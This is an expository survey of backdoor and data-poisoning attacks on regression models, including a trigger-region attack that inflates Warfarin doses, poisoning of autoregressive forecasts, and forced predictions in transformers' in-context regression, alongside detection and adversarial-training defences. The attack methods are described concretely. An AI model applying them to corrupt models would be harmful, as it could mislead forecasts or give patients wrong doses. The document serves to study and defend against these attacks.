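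A backdoor in a classifier succeeds if triggered inputs receive the attacker's chosen class. For a regression model, researchers need to measure the error both with and without the trigger. On inputs without the trigger, the error should stay close to that of a clean model. On triggered inputs, researchers measure the error from the attacker's target value, or from the correct value if the attacker only wants a large error.

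Simonov (2024), in *Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used the correct response. His trigger is a region of feature values that already occurs in the data, so the attacker changes only responses. To find the region, he ranks the features by how strongly they relate to the response. He keeps the most common values of the first feature, enough to cover 87% of the records, then does the same with each next feature until about a tenth of the records remain, which typically takes 50 to 60 features. He then sets the responses of some records in the region to the highest value in the dataset, or to a value about halfway there.

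Simonov tested the attack on OLS with 1,121 house sales and 4,683 Warfarin patients, at poisoning rates from about 1% to 7% and with all values scaled to between 0 and 1. On house prices, the MSE in the trigger region reached 0.11 to 0.14, depending on how he ranked the features, but the error on other houses also rose, to about a third of that. On the Warfarin data, the best trigger gave an MSE of about 0.3 in the trigger region and at most 0.02 elsewhere. Most true doses were below 0.15 on this scale, so the affected patients would have received several times the dose they needed. Simonov chose the 87% setting because it worked best in his trials, so an attacker who had to choose in advance might do less damage.

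In the running example, a linear model makes this kind of backdoor hard to hide. If the region is x = 0 and the attacker changes (0,0) to (0,4), the OLS fit becomes y = 2.4 + 0.2x. The squared error in the region is 5.76, but the MSE on the other four points also rises, from 0 to 0.96. A linear model with one feature cannot raise its predictions in one place only, though a model with 200 features has more freedom to do so.

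Simonov's attacker also doesn't need to act after training. Every patient whose record falls in the region gets the wrong dose, no matter who submitted the record. This is the integrity poisoning described at the start, with a more complex rule for choosing the victims. It becomes a two-phase attack only if someone later alters an input to fall in the region, which would require control of dozens of features.

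### Detecting the poisoned records

As a defence, Simonov used studentised residuals, which divide each residual by its expected size:

t = r / √(s²(1 − h))

Here s² is the estimated variance of the residuals and h is the textbook leverage. He deleted every record with |t| above 3. He scored detection with F1, which combines the share of flagged records that were poisoned with the share of poisoned records that were flagged, and equals 1 when detection is perfect.

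When the responses were set to the maximum, F1 on house prices was 0.93 at a poisoning rate of 1.25%, 0.97 at 3.4% and 0.87 at 6.4%. On the Warfarin data, F1 was 0.98 at 2.9%, but fell to 0.79 at 3.6% and 0.70 at 6.9%. Moving the responses only halfway lowered most of these scores slightly.

Some decline is unavoidable because the poisoned records increase s². If a share ε of the records have residuals of size R, then s² is at least about εR², so R/s is at most about 1/√ε. Ignoring leverage, none of these records can exceed the threshold of 3 once ε passes 1/9, or 11%, however extreme their responses are. At 6.9%, R/s is at most about 3.8, and ordinary variation will put many of the poisoned records below 3.

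Deletion also lowered the MSE, from 0.025 to 0.016 at the highest Warfarin rate. But Simonov measured this on the training data, where removing the records with the largest residuals lowers the MSE whether or not those records were poisoned. He warns that deleting most of the records in a region may leave the model unable to predict there.

He repeated the attack in federated learning, in which several parties fit models to their own data and a server combines the models. The server used FoolsGold, a defence that reduces the weight of parties whose updates resemble each other, on the assumption that attackers work towards the same goal. FoolsGold stopped the attack when two to six of the ten parties were malicious. When only one was malicious, it made the attack stronger, because that party's update resembled no other and so received a high weight.

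### Backdoors in neural networks

Simonov believed his was the first backdoor attack on linear regression. He also wrote, incorrectly, that nobody had published one on regression in general. Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, had already attacked a neural network that prices financial derivatives. They surrounded their mislabelled records with correctly labelled ones and found that the attack did not succeed without the correct ones. These presumably stop the false price from spreading to neighbouring inputs, which the linear model above could not prevent.

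The defence searches for inputs where the network's error is at a local peak and many training records lie nearby. A slower numerical solver can calculate the correct price needed to measure that error, but a clinic has no such solver for drug doses.

Many defences for classifiers test each class for a small change that moves every input into it. A class that is unusually easy to reach is probably the attacker's target. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) points out that this fails in regression because the target could be any number. It proposes DRMGuard, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from patterns in the network's outputs and internal features. DRMGuard is for models that take images, and the paper reports that it worked consistently on two regression tasks and four datasets.

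### Forecasts and retraining

When an organisation refits its model on the inputs it has received, one false submission can act first as evasion and then as poisoning. Whether it affects the next fit depends on where the organisation gets its responses. The earlier patient, whose weight was recorded as 90 kg instead of 70 kg, was given 4.5 mg instead of 3.5 mg. If the clinic later finds by monitoring that 3.5 mg is right, it stores a record of a 90 kg patient on 3.5 mg, which will pull the next fit downwards. If it stores the model's recommendation of 4.5 mg as the response, the record lies exactly on the old line and does not damage the next OLS fit.

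In forecasting, the response arrives by itself. An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series from its last d values:

x_t = θ₁x_{t−1} + … + θ_d x_{t−d}

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, give an example with θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = −0.6. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast for Wednesday is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. The forecaster then uses each forecast as an input for later ones, which gives −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday.

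Suppose a model forecasts each day's value as 0.5 times the previous day's value minus 0.6 times the value two days before, and an attacker falsifies the past values it uses. Adding 0.5 to Tuesday's value raises Wednesday's forecast by 0.25, but lowers Thursday's by 0.175 and Friday's by about 0.24. The attacker cannot produce every pattern of forecasts. Changing two past values is enough to set Wednesday's forecast to 1 and Thursday's to 10, but Friday's must then be 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4. Because the forecasts are linear in the attacker's changes, standard software can find the best attack within a convex budget, such as a limit on each day's change or on the total.

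In a test on natural-gas prices from 2014, the attacker could only raise past values, by a total of 0.1, and wanted the ten-day forecast to show either two peaks or two dips of size 0.15. He produced both peaks almost as well as any attacker could, but only one of the dips came close, so his success depended as much on the limits on his actions as on the model.

Despite the title, this is evasion, since the model stays fixed throughout. The same three researchers later called such attacks "test-set" attacks in *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2017), which uses "data poisoning" for any falsified data, whether or not the model is still learning. The paper also proposes a defence in which the forecaster independently checks one day's value so that the attacker cannot falsify it. On ten futures markets, checking the best day reduced the worst-case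 squared loss by 78% to more than 97%, which means the error itself shrank by about 53% to 83%. The most recent day was the best one to check in all ten markets, but in only 49% of 10,000 randomly generated models, so the forecaster has to calculate the best day for each model.

Once the forecaster refits, the attack also alters its training data. For example, each value in the series 8, 4, 2, 1 is half the one before, so a model with d = 1 and no intercept has θ = 0.5. The attacker reports the third value as 4 instead of 2.

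1. The fixed model forecasts 0.5 × 4 = 2 for the next day, when the true value will be 1. This is evasion.
2. The forecaster refits to 8, 4, 4 and gets θ = 0.6. The false value now serves as a response, and the forecast from it rises to 2.4.
3. The true value of 1 arrives. The forecaster refits to 8, 4, 4, 1 and gets θ = 0.54, because the false value now also serves as a feature. The next forecast is 8% too high although its only input, 1, is genuine.

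The attacker acted once, between the first and second fits. His false value raised θ as a response but lowered it as a feature.

*Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) deals with this double role. The attacker gets a gradient by multiplying the effect of each value in the series on the table of features and responses by the effect of the table on the OLS fit. In tests on artificial series of 100 values, the attacker tried to move all seven coefficients (d = 7) to chosen targets. Increasing the attacker's budget eightfold reduced the average squared distance from the nearest targets by only about a quarter, so precise control of a whole model seems hard to get this way.

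The double role also weakens the guarantees for robust regression, which depend on the fraction of corrupted rows. One false value can corrupt d + 1 rows, once as a response and d times as a feature. If d = 7, false values on 1% of days can corrupt 8% of the rows. A method that tolerates corruption in just under half the rows is then safe only if fewer than about 6% of the values are false.

An attacker may also change the environment itself instead of the data recorded about it. *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) uses methods from control engineering to plan repeated changes that make the forecasts follow a path the attacker has chosen, with as little effort as possible. The forecasts may then be accurate for the altered environment, just as a higher dose is correct for a patient who really has gained weight.

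### Regression inside a prompt

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, can do regression without changing its weights. The user supplies a prompt with examples and their known responses, followed by a new input, and the network predicts the response. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples serve as the training set, although the network's own training has already ended.

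Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, trained transformers on artificial linear problems with 20 features, 40 examples per prompt and no noise. Their attacker replaces some of the examples to force a particular prediction, and may alter the features, the responses or both. The attack is limited by the number of examples changed, as in poisoning, rather than by a small distance δ.

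They first analyse a simplified transformer with one layer, whose prediction for an input x is

(1/M) × the sum over the M examples of yᵢ xᵢᵀWx

where W is a matrix learned in training. Each example adds its own term, and nothing limits the size of a term. An attacker who replaces one example can therefore obtain any prediction at all. Suppose there is one feature, W = 1, the true rule is y = x and all 40 examples have x equal to 1 or −1. Each term is then 1 for a new input of 1, and so is the prediction. To force a prediction of 10, the attacker replaces one example with (1, 361), because (39 + 361)/40 = 10. The theorem has no limit on the size of the false value, and a simple range check would catch this one.

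Anwar and colleagues then used gradient search to attack larger transformers modelled on GPT-2. Changing the features of a single example was enough to bring the prediction close to the attacker's target, while changing only responses usually took several examples. Adding layers did not consistently make the models more robust. Longer prompts made them more robust when the attacker could change a fixed number of examples, but not when the attacker could change a fixed share.

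Under the same kind of search, attacks on OLS were also much less successful when they changed one response than when they changed one example's features. This difference reflects the search more than OLS itself. An OLS prediction is linear in every response, so an attacker can nearly always reach any target by changing a single response far enough, but the search stopped after 1,000 small steps. The results for transformers are likewise lower bounds on what an attacker could do.

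Anwar and colleagues used the attacks to test a common theory that such transformers carry out OLS internally. When they applied attacks designed against one method to the other, the two methods' predictions diverged as the attacker's target became more extreme, especially for attacks designed against the transformer. Attacks also transferred poorly between large transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. Jagielski and colleagues' poison usually transferred well, but in their experiments the attacker and the analyst used the same regression method on similar data.

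Anwar and colleagues defended the network with adversarial training, attacking prompts while it was learning and training it to give the right answer anyway. Training on prompts with three altered examples made the network much more robust to seven altered examples, or 17.5% of the prompt. Accuracy on clean prompts fell moderately after training against false responses and very little after training against false features. Adversarial training worked about as well when applied for a shorter time to an already trained network as when used from the start.

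In linear regression, adversarial training was an unreliable defence against poisoning because it made the model robust to changes in one patient's features. Here the network's input is a whole training set, so adversarial training makes its way of fitting data more robust. The evidence is still limited to artificial, noise-free problems and attacks found by gradient search, and this defence has no guarantee like those for filtering.

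Tabular foundation models apply the same idea to real tables. TabPFN, for example, takes a table of labelled records as its context and predicts new rows without updating its weights. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, 2025) reports that TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, are vulnerable to evasion. One of the proposed defences improved robustness on several benchmarks by gradually replacing the records in the context with adversarially altered ones, without changing the weights.

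*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees, on 49 classification datasets. Under one kind of poisoning, TabPFN's average score fell from 0.854 to 0.828 and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.782. Under another kind, both scores fell by about 0.01. So learning from context did not make TabPFN more fragile than XGBoost in these two tests, but classification scores are weak evidence about the size of errors in regression.

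### Sorting by time or by function

The usual definition separates poisoning from evasion by whether the attack comes before or after the model's parameters are fixed. The alternative definition separates them by how the false data are used. An attack is poisoning if the data serve as evidence about the rule relating inputs to outputs, and evasion if they describe the case to be predicted.

| Attack | Data changed | Parameters fixed? | Must act in both phases? | By time | By function |
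|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an added trigger | Training records, then an input | No, then yes | Yes | Both | Both |
| Simonov's trigger region | Training responses | No | No | Poisoning | Poisoning |
| False past values, fixed forecaster | Input | Yes | No | Evasion | Evasion |
| False past values, forecaster refits | Input that becomes training data | Yes, until the refit | No | Both | Both |
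| False example in a prompt | Example in the context | Yes | No | Evasion | Poisoning |
| False new input in a prompt | Input | Yes | No | Evasion | Evasion |

The two definitions disagree only about the false example in a prompt, where the definition based on function is more useful. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, as in a poisoning problem, the attacker could change a few examples as much as he liked, and the share he changed determined his success. An analyst could therefore reasonably try trimming or filtering the examples before they reach the network. Calling the attack evasion would instead suggest a small budget δ and a defence that limits the model's sensitivity to each feature.

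To sort attacks by function, the analyst has to know how the model uses each piece of data. This is obvious for OLS but partly guesswork for a transformer, as the failure of OLS attacks to transfer suggests. A prompt in ordinary language may also not separate examples from questions at all.

It is easier to establish when an attack happened than to establish the function of the altered data. An investigator needs to know the time to decide which access logs to check and whether the attacker could have tested the changes on the finished model. The time also helps to predict how long the damage will last, since a false example in a prompt affects only the predictions made from that prompt. Function is the better guide for choosing a defence, but a clinic that has just discovered an attack would first need to find out when it happened.
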